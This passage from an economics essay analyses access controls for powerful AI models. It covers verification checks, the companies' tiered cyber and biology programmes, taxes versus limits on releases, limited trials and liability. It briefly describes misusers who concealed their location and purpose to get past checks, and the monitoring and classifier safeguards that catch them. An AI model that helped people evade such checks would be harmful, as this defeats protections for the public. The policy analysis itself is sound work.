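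For access to a model, let *v* be what a user gains from it after paying the price, and let *k* be what some condition of access costs that user. The condition keeps honest users (*H*) and drives away misusers (*M*) if

*k*_H < *v*_H and *k*_M > *v*_M

A condition that burdens all users equally can keep out misusers and still admit honest users only if honest users value access more than misusers do. In the running example, an honest user gains at most $380 a year from access and a misuser $4,980, so any equal burden heavy enough to deter misusers drives away all the honest users first.

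This is a problem for deliberately burdensome procedures, which economists call ordeals. Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser argued in 1982 that a government can direct aid to the needy by making it tedious to claim, because people with better uses for their time will not bother. Suppose that applying for the model takes six hours a year and that everyone values an hour at $30. The $180 burden drives away the same 450,000 legitimate users as raising the price from $20 to $200, and no misusers. But the provider at least receives the money from a higher price, while the hours are lost. The 500,000 legitimate users who remain lose $90 million worth of time, which raises the annual loss from $60 million to $150 million. In practice, a hospital's only security technician may also have less time to spare than an attacker who is in no hurry.

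Some conditions of access burden misusers more than honest users. Having to give a real name and accept monitoring may matter little to an honest user, but it gives the police a lead on a misuser. If this raises a misuser's chance of punishment by ten percentage points, and the misuser would pay $100,000 to avoid being punished, the condition is equivalent to a $10,000 charge, which is more than the model is worth to them. The condition would do little to deter someone who expects to die in an attack, or an agent protected by their government.

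### What a $10 check achieves

Suppose the provider spends $10 checking each applicant, and the check stops 90% of misusers but wrongly refuses 5% of legitimate users.

| | No check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate users admitted | 950,000 | 902,500 |
| Gain from legitimate use | $180.5 million | $171.5 million |
| Misusers admitted | 100 | 10 |
| Harm | $200 million | $20 million |
| Cost of checking | $0 | $9.5 million |
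| Net | −$19.5 million | $142 million |

This is a large improvement, and it doesn't depend on an especially accurate check. With the other numbers unchanged, a check that stopped only 20% of misusers would still leave a small net gain.

Yet the check turns away 47,500 legitimate users along with 90 misusers, so only about 0.2% of those refused are misusers. Legitimate applicants outnumber misusers by 9,500 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces far more refusals than catching most of the misusers does. A refusal is therefore very weak evidence against a person, and a provider that shared its list of refused applicants with other companies would mostly be casting suspicion on innocent people.

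Appeals can help, but they have to be strict. Suppose every user who was refused access asks for a second review, each review costs $50, and reviewers readmit 80% of the legitimate users. The reviews cost $2.4 million and restore $7.2 million of legitimate use, a net gain of $4.8 million. Each readmitted misuser does $2 million of harm, so the appeals do more harm than good if reviewers readmit more than two of the 90 misusers.

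Anderljung and Hazell call the general problem the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, because almost any attempt to stop bad uses also hinders good ones. To judge a restriction, they multiply the Value Ratio, which is 1.11 in the running example, by a "Targetedness Ratio":

(% of misuses caught / % of uses caught) × (average effect on misuses / average effect on uses)

For the $10 check, the first fraction is 90/5, or 18. The second is 1, because anyone the check refuses loses all access. The check scores about 20, so it prevents about $20 of harm for every $1 of legitimate use it destroys. The lottery that turned away half of all applicants scores 1.11, and the price increase to $200 scores zero because it stops no misuse. The score leaves out the $9.5 million cost of checking.

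The second fraction matters when a provider can do something milder than refuse. When the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5, a model for general use, catch a biology request, the request goes to the less capable Opus 5. If the weaker model gave honest users three quarters of the value and gave misusers no help, the average effect on uses would be a quarter as large as with refusal, and the score would rise from 20 to about 80.

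### Checking only the people who ask for something risky

Most people never ask a model for help with virology or breaking into networks, so there is little reason to check them. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes checking users based on the subject of the model's answer instead of checking every account. As the model responds, a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) determines whether the answer belongs to a risky field such as advanced virology. If it does, the system checks whether the user has credentials for that field and stops the answer if not. Ordinary questions need no verification, and the system refuses clearly harmful requests from anyone.

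In Wybitul's initial version, the credential is an institutional affiliation that an outside company has verified. The system lets a borderline answer continue but records it for later review. It also logs verified users' activity for auditors.

In the running example, suppose that only 1% of legitimate users need the risky abilities, as with the tax on hazardous capabilities. The provider then checks only the 9,500 legitimate users who need them and the 100 misusers. With the same error rates, it wrongly refuses 475 people instead of 47,500 and spends $96,000 on checks instead of $9.5 million. The net gain is about $160 million, and 16% of those refused are now misusers. With so few applicants, the provider can also afford a more thorough check. If spending $1,000 per applicant stopped 99 of the 100 misusers, the net gain would be about $169 million.

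All this depends on the classifier, and a separate classifier may fail to interpret the text it monitors if the main model is more capable. Wybitul suggests building the classifier into the model. Training would update a small module only on examples from the risky field, and would teach a gate to switch the module on whenever a task requires that knowledge. Switching it on would then trigger the credential check. Wybitul describes this idea as theoretical and says it still needs testing in large language models.

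Credentials cannot ensure that only users who mean no harm get access. A laboratory can confirm that someone works there, but not what that person intends. In computer security, some credentials mainly prove skill, so an attacker can have the same certificate as a defender.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic require

Anthropic and OpenAI now run tiered programmes for computer security. The rules below come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) and OpenAI's help pages for Daybreak.

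| Tier | Who can apply | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | For individuals: identity check, paid plan, physical security key |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Separate approval with stronger verification |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Identity or business check, description of the work |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Evidence such as accreditation, certificates or past test reports |
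| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authority to test critical systems, review with the US government |

Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and on Red Team Access in two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. Approval changes which requests a model will fulfill. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks for a working demonstration of a published software flaw. The default model refuses, but the version for verified defenders writes it. When the user asks to try the attack on a live computer, that version also refuses, while a model for more closely vetted users complies.

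Verification at the lowest tier doesn't unlock much of the most sensitive work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives results for a set of advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack. The general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its normal safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is available only through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. The test doesn't separate requests by who is asking, so it doesn't measure false refusals, and its results are weak evidence about the routine defensive work Blue is intended for. But Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had met high refusal rates across the leading models.

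Neither company's programme rules state what share of applicants it approves, how many honest applicants it refuses or how many misusers it accepts. So outsiders cannot replace the 90% and 5% in the running example with real figures.

OpenAI grants trusted access for biology only to organisations. Its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks for a verifiable identity and affiliation, and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. It also requires controls against misuse by insiders, which partly addresses the risk that someone at a reputable organisation means harm. For GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's most capable model for the life sciences, *Request access* adds that the research should have "clear public benefit".

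Anthropic accepted many false refusals at first. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because it judged that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. The alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months while it improved the safeguards. In August 2026 a retrained classifier cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%, mostly by letting through everyday questions about health and schoolwork. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked. Later that month, according to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, the company was working with the US government to set up an access programme for professionals. Its Life Sciences Verification Program now offers them more permissive safeguards.

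### Who gets left out

Error rates probably differ among applicants. A bank can easily produce an audit certificate and a list of certified testers. A security firm applying for Anthropic's Red Team Access needs only one recognised proof of its work, such as a testing accreditation or recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued flaw. A smaller firm without any such proof must instead show, among other things, a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent client work. A capable firm that opened six months ago and has none of the recognised proofs would therefore not qualify for Red Team Access.

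These exclusions can be expensive because defenders protect other people. In the earlier example, 1,000 software maintainers each prevent $20,000 of losses to others. If the check refuses half of them, perhaps because many are volunteers with no employer to vouch for them, other people lose $10 million of protection. That exceeds the $9 million that all 47,500 false refusals cost the refused users.

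Company policies on giving individuals access changed within months. In April 2026, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's broad verification with Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview to a short list of organisations. By the autumn, Anthropic was letting individual maintainers apply for Defense Access, which includes its Mythos models, while OpenAI offered reduced refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra only through Daybreak Red, which individuals cannot apply for.

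Defenders in poorer countries face further obstacles. A paid plan and a security key take a larger share of income in Kenya than in California. Foreign users also depend on American policy. Turner mentions in *Anthropic Expands Life Sciences Push With Claude Science* that Anthropic was preparing to restore worldwide access to Fable 5 after the United States lifted export controls.

Providers can give some of these defenders the model's results instead of access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access poses the greatest risk because it lets a user steer the model towards an attack. A customer who receives only a suggested patch cannot do that. OpenAI likewise lets approved security companies use its cyber models on behalf of clients, who get no access themselves. A hospital can then benefit without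 being vetted itself, but it has to pay one of the approved companies.

### Privacy and the power of gatekeepers

People who pass verification also give up some privacy. Anthropic may ask an individual for a passport or other photo ID and a live selfie, and it normally requires members of its cyber programme to let it retain their data. A security team's data can include details of flaws the team has not yet fixed. If each legitimate user in the running example valued the lost privacy at $50 a year, 125,000 of them would never apply for the $10 check, and the net gain would fall from $142 million to about $101 million.

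A company that decides who may use its strongest models has power over researchers, security firms and possibly its own competitors. OpenAI's biology terms allow it to suspend access "in its sole discretion" and without a refund. Anthropic reserves similar discretion to narrow or withdraw access to its cyber programme when it sees activity that violates its policies. A firm that has built its business around a model could lose access to it without an independent hearing.

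OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that it is not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and promises clear, objective criteria. But under its current rules, OpenAI also considers an applicant's ability to strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which leaves plenty of room for judgement.

Wybitul wants providers to publish their requirements so that honest users can prepare, but Anderljung and Hazell warn that people can avoid detection more easily when they know the procedure, as drivers do when they know where the speed cameras are. Providers could reasonably publish the entry requirements and the grounds for removal while keeping the details of monitoring private. Having an outside body verify credentials and hear appeals would reduce the developer's power, but it would mean sharing personal data more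 widely.

### Evasion

Some misusers will get past any check. The Tom's Guide article *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes users who concealed their location and the purpose of their work. Anthropic eventually found them. This shows why a host should keep monitoring users after giving them access, since a pattern across many requests can reveal what a single request does not.

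The misusers who evade a check are probably the most capable ones. In the running example, the ten who get through do a tenth of the harm. If they did half of it, the check would prevent $100 million of harm rather than $180 million, and the net gain would be $62 million. The share of misusers a check stops, 90% in the example, is therefore a poor measure of its value unless one also knows how dangerous the rest are.

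### Why published weights cannot be screened later

A host can tighten its rules after launch. OpenAI told existing individual members of Daybreak to adopt physical security keys by 1 October 2026 or lose access. A developer that has published its weights cannot impose new conditions on people who already have them. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) add that licence terms are a weak substitute for this control. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Chinese users allegedly put its models to military purposes anyway.

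Screening people before they download the weights doesn't help much either. A host that wrongly approves a misuser has admitted only that person, but a misuser who passes a download check can give the model to all the others. In the running example, the ten misusers who pass would do $20 million of harm on a host, but if one of them shared the weights with the 90 who were refused, the harm would return to $200 million. Even a very trustworthy group is risky if it is large. If 1,000 approved users each had a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 63%.

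Open-weight models from other developers also limit how much harm a host's check can prevent. In February, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) predicted that cyber-capable open-weight models would soon be widely available. If everyone the $10 check refused used such a model to do exactly what they would have done on the host, the check would prevent no harm and would waste $9.5 million a year. Companies that host open models could screen their own customers, but a misuser could use any company that didn't.

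## Should a regulator tax a risky release or limit it?

Nobody can screen the people who use published weights, so a government that wants to prevent misuse has to influence the developer's decision to release them. It can tax the developer for the expected harm and let the developer decide, or it can limit what the developer may release and to how many people. A regulator who knew every cost and benefit could get the same result either way. The choice matters because regulators are uncertain about the costs and benefits and may disagree with developers about the danger.

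### Weitzman's rule

Weitzman (1974), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, asked whether a tax or a quota works better when the regulator is unsure of producers' compliance costs. A tax fixes the cost of the last unit of compliance but leaves the amount of compliance uncertain, while a quota fixes the amount and leaves the cost uncertain (Pizer 1997, *Prices vs. Quantities Revisited*).

Weitzman treats whatever is regulated as a good, so that pollution, for instance, becomes clean air. For a hosted AI model, the good could be the share of risky requests that the host blocks. If *B* is the harm that blocking prevents and *C* is its cost, including the honest work it obstructs, the advantage of a price over a limit is approximately

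Δ ≈ σ²(*B*″ + *C*″) / (2*C*″²)

σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about marginal cost, the cost of blocking one more percentage point of the requests. *C*″ is the rate at which marginal cost rises as the host blocks more. *B*″ is the rate at which marginal benefit changes, and it is negative because each further point prevents less harm than the one before. A tax is better than a limit when Δ is positive, which happens when marginal cost rises faster than marginal benefit falls.

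Suppose the regulator wants the host to block 50% of risky requests, because it expects blocking one more percentage point to cost the host $100,000 and prevent $100,000 of harm. Each additional point costs $2,000 more to block than the one before, and the regulator's estimate of each point's cost is equally likely to be $20,000 too high or too low. If the regulator charges the host $100,000 for each point left unblocked, the host blocks 60% when its costs are lower than estimated and 40% when they are higher. Under a limit, it blocks 50% in both cases.

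| Fall in marginal benefit with each point blocked | Advantage of the tax over the limit |
|---|---|
| $1,000 | $50,000 |
| $2,000 | $0 |
| $10,000 | −$400,000 |

In the first row, the exact amount of blocking matters little, and the tax has the advantage that the host blocks more when blocking is cheap. In the last row, harm rises steeply once the host blocks less than 50%, so the extra damage at 40% far exceeds the gain from the tax's flexibility. Weitzman's example is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Offering airlines a price per flight would get the flights at the lowest cost, but might not get enough of them.

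Harm from AI misuse could rise steeply once there are more attacks than defenders can handle. A team that can repair ten flaws a month may cope with ten attacks but not with twenty. In the running example, though, each misuser does $2 million of harm no matter how many others there are, so *B*″ is zero and the formula favours a price. Charging the host $2 million for each misuser it admits would leave the host free to find the cheapest effective check. But the regulator would have to count the misusers, which is difficult because they hide.

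Uncertainty about the size of the harm doesn't appear in the formula. A host decides how much to block by comparing its costs with the tax, so a mistake about harm is equally damaging under a tax or a limit. This changes if the costs and benefits of blocking rise together. Safeguards may be most expensive on the most capable models, where they also prevent the most harm. A tax would then lead hosts to block less when blocking is most valuable, which is a further reason for a limit.

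Weitzman also found that prices gain an advantage when there are many producers with independent costs, because those with lower compliance costs do more to comply. This advantage is smaller in an industry with a few leading developers that use similar methods. *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman 2019) finds that when harm crosses borders, each government can use the same comparison of slopes to choose its instrument, provided that the governments' uncertainties are independent.

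### Publishing is a yes-or-no act

The formula relies on small adjustments around a target. A host can make them, for example by blocking 51% of risky requests instead of 49%, but a developer releasing a model's weights cannot, because publishing 51% of the weights does not produce 51% of the effect. Weitzman notes that when costs and benefits don't have the usual smooth shape, there may be no price that produces a given level of output.

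A tax on publication therefore also gives the developer a yes-or-no choice, and it publishes if the release is worth more to it than the tax. This would lead to the right decision if the developer received all the benefits, but most of the benefits of free weights go to users. In the earlier case, a release gives users $180.5 million of value and adds $100 million of harm, so it should go ahead. But a developer that gives the weights away and earns only $30 million from related services would not pay a $100 million tax to publish them. A regulator that issued permits could approve the release, though it would have to estimate the value to users itself.

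Limits are also easier to monitor than taxes. Weitzman gives the example of waste seeping from open-pit mines. Measuring the pollution is almost impossible, but checking whether a mine has installed the required equipment is fairly easy. Similarly, nobody can measure the harm from downloaded weights, but a regulator can check whether a model passed a test before its release.

Some of a developer's decisions about publication can still be a matter of degree, such as how many people may use a hosted version first, how long to wait before publishing and how strong to make the safeguards. Weitzman's rule applies more naturally to these decisions.

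### Whose harm the developer counts

Guerreiro and colleagues model the release decision itself. A developer can sell a model to as many as *N* people in each of two periods. Each user gains a benefit *u*, after allowing for any harm the model does to that user, and the developer charges the full amount. Each user also does some expected harm, *e*, to every person in the population. If the developer suffers from this harm only as much as any other person does, it gains from releasing the model to everyone when

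*u* ≥ *e*

A planner, meaning an imaginary official who counts everyone's gains and losses, would release it only when

*u* ≥ (*N* + 1)*e*

The extra 1 is the developer's own loss. If each user gains $200 and there are a million people, the developer tolerates up to $200 of harm from each user to each person, while the planner tolerates about 0.02 cents, a millionth as much. At the developer's limit, a million users would gain $200 million and do $200 trillion of harm. If the developer suffered none of the harm itself, it would tolerate any amount.

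Real developers also worry about lawsuits, customers and their reputations, and Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public though no legal order required it. The factor of a million therefore applies to a company without these concerns. It still shows why a developer's willingness to publish is poor evidence that publication is safe for everyone else.

Suppose nobody knows whether an AI model is safe or dangerous. If it is dangerous, each user does a total of $600 of harm to other people, and the developer bears none of it. The regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that the model is dangerous, so it expects $300 of harm from each user against a benefit of $200. Releasing the model to a million people would lose an expected $100 million in the first period. But if the regulator could learn that the model was safe, release would gain $200 million in the second period.

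A limited trial can provide that information. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the chance that a trial reveals the truth be the square root of the share of the population taking part. A trial with 1% of people then has a 10% chance, and one with 25% has a 50% chance. If *s* is the share and the two periods count equally, the trial's expected value in millions of dollars is

100√*s* − 100*s*

The first term is a 50% chance of gaining $200 million later, multiplied by the chance of learning the truth. The second term is the expected loss during the trial. The best share is a quarter, or 250,000 people, which gives an expected gain of $25 million.

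### Why taxes fail when beliefs differ

A tax imposed after the harm would make the developer pay for any damage its users did. Guerreiro and colleagues show that this works if the developer and the regulator have the same beliefs about the danger. The developer would then face the same expected costs and benefits as society, so it would choose the 250,000-person trial on its own.

Now suppose the developer thinks the chance of danger is only 10%. It expects a tax bill of $60 per user and can sell access for $200, so it releases the model to everyone immediately. The tax rate is correct, but the developer thinks it probably won't have to pay. A developer who was certain that the model was safe would ignore the tax. Another problem with charging for harm afterwards is that even a developer with accurate beliefs may be unable to pay for a very large loss.

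The regulator could instead charge for expected harm beforehand, using its own estimate of $300 per user. The developer would then lose $100 on each user in the first period, so it would not release the model to everyone. But it would still run too large a trial. Because it thinks there is a 90% chance that the trial will go well, it values the trial at

180√*s* − 100*s*

and chooses *s* = 0.81, or 810,000 people. The regulator has corrected the developer's estimate of the harm, but not its optimism about what the trial will show.

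An extra charge could correct that too. In this example it would be 80√*s* million dollars, or $40 million for a trial of 250,000 people. To set it, the regulator has to know that the developer puts the chance of danger at 10%. If the developer agreed with the regulator's 50%, the same charge would shrink its trial to 10,000 people. Asking the developer doesn't help, because any developer can claim to be worried in order to pay less.

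Guerreiro and colleagues find that when a developer's beliefs are hidden from the regulator, the best tax rate for the first period is a compromise between the kinds of developer the regulator might face, so it is generally wrong for any particular one. The second period is easier, because by then the regulator only needs to set the tax at zero for a model worth releasing and take all the revenue from one that is not.

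### A limited trial and then a decision

With a limit, the regulator can reach the planner's ideal outcome without knowing what developers believe. The regulator permits a trial with at most 250,000 users, then either approves the model for everyone or orders its withdrawal. Optimistic developers would all like a larger trial, so they stop at the limit. Guerreiro and colleagues find that this is the best policy.

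The difference between limits and taxes is less absolute than it sounds. Guerreiro and colleagues compare limits with a tax that charges the same rate for every user. They acknowledge that a tax with a sudden jump could achieve the same result as a limit, for instance by taking all of the developer's revenue if it admits even one user too many. Such a tax is effectively a limit, much like the prohibitive tax on hazardous capabilities discussed earlier.

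Financial regulators already run trials of this kind, called regulatory sandboxes. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced them in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have followed. American and German authorities have programmes for testing self-driving cars in controlled conditions.

Misuse is harder to test for than a fault in a car because a misuser can behave well during a trial and wait for the full release. Misusers may also be too rare to appear in a trial. With the running example's 100 misusers among about 950,000 subscribers, a random trial of 10,000 people would include about one on average, and there is a 35% chance that it would include none. Choosing trustworthy people for the trial makes it safer but less informative about misuse. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing as a limited trial, but Anthropic chose the project's partners, so it could reveal more about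 the model's abilities than about what criminals would do with it.

Trials are therefore better for measuring what a model can do, how well its safeguards resist attack and how quickly defenders can respond than for predicting how many people will misuse it. For that prediction, a regulator has to rely on the record of similar models already in use.

### When nobody can withdraw the model

The second stage of this policy requires that the regulator be able to withdraw the model. Guerreiro and colleagues treat irreversible release as a special case, in which the regulator makes only one decision. The regulator permits release if the expected benefit is at least as large as the expected harm to everyone, and forbids it otherwise.

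In the example, the regulator would forbid the release because it expects $300 of harm and $200 of benefit. Half the time, that decision would block a safe model that would have been worth $200 million each period. Releasing the weights to a small group first would not solve the problem, because any member could pass them on.

A developer can still run the trial on its own computers and publish the weights afterwards. This keeps the first stage reversible, but it delays the benefits that only open weights provide. Because people can modify published weights, the regulator would also need a worst-case test like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss.

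### Gans's case for taxes

*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024, revised 2025) reaches a more favourable conclusion about taxes. In its model, two competing technologies may each turn out to be harmful. After a first period of use, the regulator taxes each technology by the amount of harm it now expects from that technology. Companies then make the best choices about which technology to use, and scientists about which to improve, given a particular assumption about how research effort turns into success.

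The results differ because the models make different assumptions about what people believe. In Gans's model, everyone starts with the same estimate of the chance of harm, so the regulator and the companies agree on the size of a tax equal to expected harm. Gans also assumes that early use is worthwhile despite the risk, so the regulator has nothing to correct in the first period. Guerreiro and colleagues drop both assumptions, and their advance tax fails in the first period because the developer expects more from the trial than the regulator does.

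If beliefs are shared, a tax has an advantage over a ban. Suppose each improvement to a technology adds $100 of value and the technology does $150 of harm. Its use is then justified only after two improvements. A $150 tax keeps the technology out of use until the second improvement arrives, while a ban removes any reason to work on it. Gans finds that when a technology is known to be harmful, a tax does at least as well as a ban on its use. However, if the harm were $250, two improvements would not justify its use, and Gans concludes that very large harms strengthen the case for prohibition.

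Which assumption is more accurate depends on the kind of misuse. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) cites a survey of experts and forecasters about extreme risks from AI, in which the 75th percentile estimate was about 100 times the 25th. With so much disagreement, a tax based on a regulator's estimate would strike many developers as absurdly high or low. Fraud and spam happen often enough for regulators and developers to count the losses, so their estimates should be closer and a charge on the host should be more workable.

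### Learning by waiting and learning by using

In the trial example, the regulator learns only because some people use the model. Other information arrives with time, for example from laboratory tests or research on defences. Whether the regulator should wait depends on which kind of information matters more.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study how quickly to adopt a technology such as generative AI when society gradually learns about the risk of misuse. They find that adoption should be gradual and, in most cases, convex, meaning slow at first and faster later. Early caution keeps losses small while the danger is most uncertain and leaves less to undo if society learns of serious harm.

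Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster improvement in a technology can call for slower adoption, even though it makes the technology more valuable. This happens when the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity. A model that becomes ten times as useful to a security team may become ten times as useful to an attacker, so an economy that already depends on it has more to lose if the danger proves real. They add that applying the same rule to every industry helps but is generally not enough, which supports treating a film studio's use of a model differently from a virology laboratory's.

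Their model assumes that people learn about the danger whether or not anyone adopts the technology. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) shows that this assumption matters a great deal. In Gans's alternative, the chance of discovering a real danger equals the share of the economy that adopts AI in the first period, so people learn nothing if nobody adopts it.

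The table below applies Gans's model to the earlier figures of $200 of benefit and $600 of possible harm, weighting both periods equally. It shows the best share of people to give access to the AI model in the first period.

| Chance that the model is dangerous | No learning | Learning by using, reversible | Learning by using, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 46% |
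| 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At a 35% chance of danger, expected harm is $210 per user, so adoption would be a mistake if nobody learned anything from it. If society can reverse adoption, giving everyone the model is still worthwhile because it reveals whether the model is safe. Society loses $10 per person in the first period but has a 65% chance of gaining $200 per person in the second. If adoption is irreversible, a little under half the population should have the model at first. At a 25% chance of danger, irreversibility means that an official who would otherwise release the model to everyone should withhold it from a quarter of the population.

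If society learns about the model only from tests, adopting it early has no value as an experiment. When adoption is reversible, society should adopt the model now if its expected benefits exceed its expected harms, and otherwise wait for the results. When adoption is irreversible, even an optimistic official has a reason to delay.

Gans suggests that tests are most reliable when the process being tested stays the same in the real world, as with many physical products, and less reliable when AI interacts with human behaviour. With misuse, evaluators can measure in advance whether a model can break into a network, but not how many criminals will try or how well their victims will respond.

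Learning by using works well with hosted access, because the provider can observe misuse and act on what it finds, but badly with published weights, because investigators may never find out which model an attacker used. The irreversible column also makes open weights look better than they are, because it assumes that a regulator could release a model to 46% of the population and keep it from the rest. In the first period, a regulator can only release weights to everyone or to no one.

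Waiting also deprives users of a release's benefits. With open weights, users lose less if a hosted version is available in the meantime, because they miss only the additional benefits of openness. People whose privacy rules keep them from using a hosted model lose more.

### Limits that move with the evidence

A regulator may not know what a developer could learn, or how fast. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the policy that does best in the worst case, whatever the developer's private research turns up. In their model, a developer advances a technology and can stop at any point but cannot undo its advances. The developer always wants to go at least as far as the regulator would with the same information.

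Their best policy charges an up-front fee, adds no further tax as development proceeds, and sets a hard limit. Without a further tax, the developer stays responsive to bad news. If the developer becomes worried enough to stop, the more cautious regulator would want to stop too, so the regulator has no reason to distort that decision. The hard limit restrains the developer when it becomes a little more confident, but not confident enough for the regulator.

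Suppose a developer will continue if it thinks there is at least a 60% chance that the technology is safe, while the regulator would require 90%. Each month without a disaster raises the developer's confidence slightly, from 60% to 65% to 70%. It continues each time, although the regulator would have stopped on the same evidence. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this weak optimism, and they show that under a tax proportional to development, it can make the regulator's losses arbitrarily large. Weak optimism is especially dangerous when harm is rare and extreme, because even a dangerous technology would then be expected to go a long time without a disaster.

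When the regulator is also learning, the best policy is to raise or lower the limit as the regulator's own estimate of safety changes, not as the developer grows more confident. For a hosted model, this could mean letting in more users as outside tests and incident records improve. For weights, a regulator can raise the level of capability that developers may publish, but lowering it later affects only future models. The limit should therefore rise more cautiously for weights than for hosted access.

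### How good does the regulator have to be?

All these results favour limits partly because they assume a capable and public-spirited regulator. Guerreiro and colleagues measure welfare by the planner's beliefs, so when the developer and the planner disagree, the developer is wrong by assumption. The table below drops that assumption and compares policies in the earlier example, both when the regulator's 50% estimate of danger is right and when the developer's 10% estimate is.

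| Policy | Value if the regulator is right | Value if the developer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted release to everyone, with withdrawal if dangerous | $0 | $320 million |
| Trial of 250,000 people, then a decision | $25 million | $125 million |
| Trial of 10,000 people, if that is enough to reveal the truth | $99 million | $181 million |
| Immediate publication of weights | −$200 million | $280 million |

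The larger trial is worth $25 million more than hosted release to everyone if the regulator is right, and $195 million less if the developer is right. An outsider should therefore prefer the trial only if they are about 89% sure that the regulator is the better judge. If a trial of 10,000 people were enough to show who was right, being 58% sure would be enough. A slow and uninformative trial is hard to justify for a model that its host can withdraw.

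Compared with publishing the weights, however, the larger trial gains $225 million if the regulator is right and loses $155 million if the developer is right, so 41% confidence in the regulator is enough to justify the trial. For the small, informative trial, 25% is enough. A regulator with a mediocre record could therefore be worth listening to about an irreversible release, even if it might do more harm than good by restricting a hosted one.

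These figures also assume that the regulator reads the trial results correctly. Suppose that after the 10,000-person trial it approves some dangerous models and rejects some safe ones, with the same error rate for both. If the regulator's 50% estimate is right, each percentage point of error costs $3 million. An error rate of 33% eliminates the whole $99 million, so refusing every model would do equally well. Koh and Sanguanmoo stress expertise for a similar reason, since a limit that changes with the regulator's beliefs is only as good as those beliefs. CAISI's budget is tiny compared with those of the developers whose models it would have to judge.

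Companies may also influence the decision in their own interest, which economists call regulatory capture. Guerreiro and colleagues recognise this as a significant risk, but their model leaves it out. A developer that wants to publish has a reason to play down the danger, while a rival that sells hosted access has a reason to exaggerate it. In the first pricing example, competition from published weights would have removed most of the $16 million a month that the monopolist earned, so such a company could gain millions of dollars for every month that a regulator delayed another developer's release.

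Taxes are open to lobbying too. Weitzman considers a case where an executive agency sets prices and the legislature sets quantities. The agency can adjust its prices more easily, but this puts it in more danger of "caving in to special interest groups". An adjustable limit on AI releases would have the same weakness if an agency could change it without explanation. Publishing the test results behind each change would make favouritism easier to detect, although some results about hazardous capabilities would have to stay secret.

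## Can liability make developers count the harm?

A regulator that taxes or limits releases has to estimate the harm in advance. Under liability, a court makes the developer pay the victims after the harm has happened. A developer that expects to pay can compare the cost of a safeguard with the damages it would avoid, much as it would under a Pigouvian tax. The people who know the model best then decide which safeguards to buy.

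Courts use two main rules. Strict liability makes a developer pay for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was, while negligence makes it pay only if it failed to take reasonable care.

### The judgment-proof problem

A court cannot collect more than the developer has. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, pointed out that a person with $30,000 treats a possible $100,000 judgment exactly like a $30,000 one. Let *x* be spending on care, *p*(*x*) the chance of an accident, *h* the harm and *y* the injurer's assets. Society's cost is *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, but under strict liability the injurer's cost is only

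*x* + *p*(*x*) · min(*y*, *h*)

Suppose a developer with $10 billion of assets has a model with a 0.2% chance of causing $100 billion of harm. A $50 million precaution would cut the chance to 0.1%, which would reduce expected harm by $100 million, so the precaution is worth taking. But the developer can lose at most $10 billion, so the precaution would reduce its own expected loss by only $10 million, and the developer would not spend the $50 million.

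The same limit also distorts the decision to release the model. Without the precaution, the expected harm is $200 million, of which the developer expects to pay $20 million. It would therefore release the model if doing so earned it $30 million.

Shavell found that a negligence rule reduces the problem, because taking proper care removes liability, while under strict liability it only makes a judgment less likely. If a court regards the $50 million precaution as reasonable care, a developer with more than $25 billion will take it to escape liability. Under strict liability, the precaution is worth its cost only to a developer with more than $50 billion. The firm with $10 billion won't take it under either rule.

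*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) makes the same point about larger losses. A developer worth less than $1 trillion can choose between a release with a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage and a more profitable one with a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Strict liability gives it no reason to choose the safer release, since either disaster would bankrupt it. Under negligence, its lawyers can at least argue that extra care might save the company.

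### Which developers can pay?

By 2026 several AI developers, including Google's parent Alphabet, were each worth more than $1 trillion. A company of that size would take the precaution in the example under either rule. The table shows how much each developer would save under strict liability by cutting the chance of a disaster by 0.1 percentage points.

| Developer's assets | If the harm is $100 billion | If the harm is $16 trillion |
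|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| $10 billion | $10 million | $10 million |
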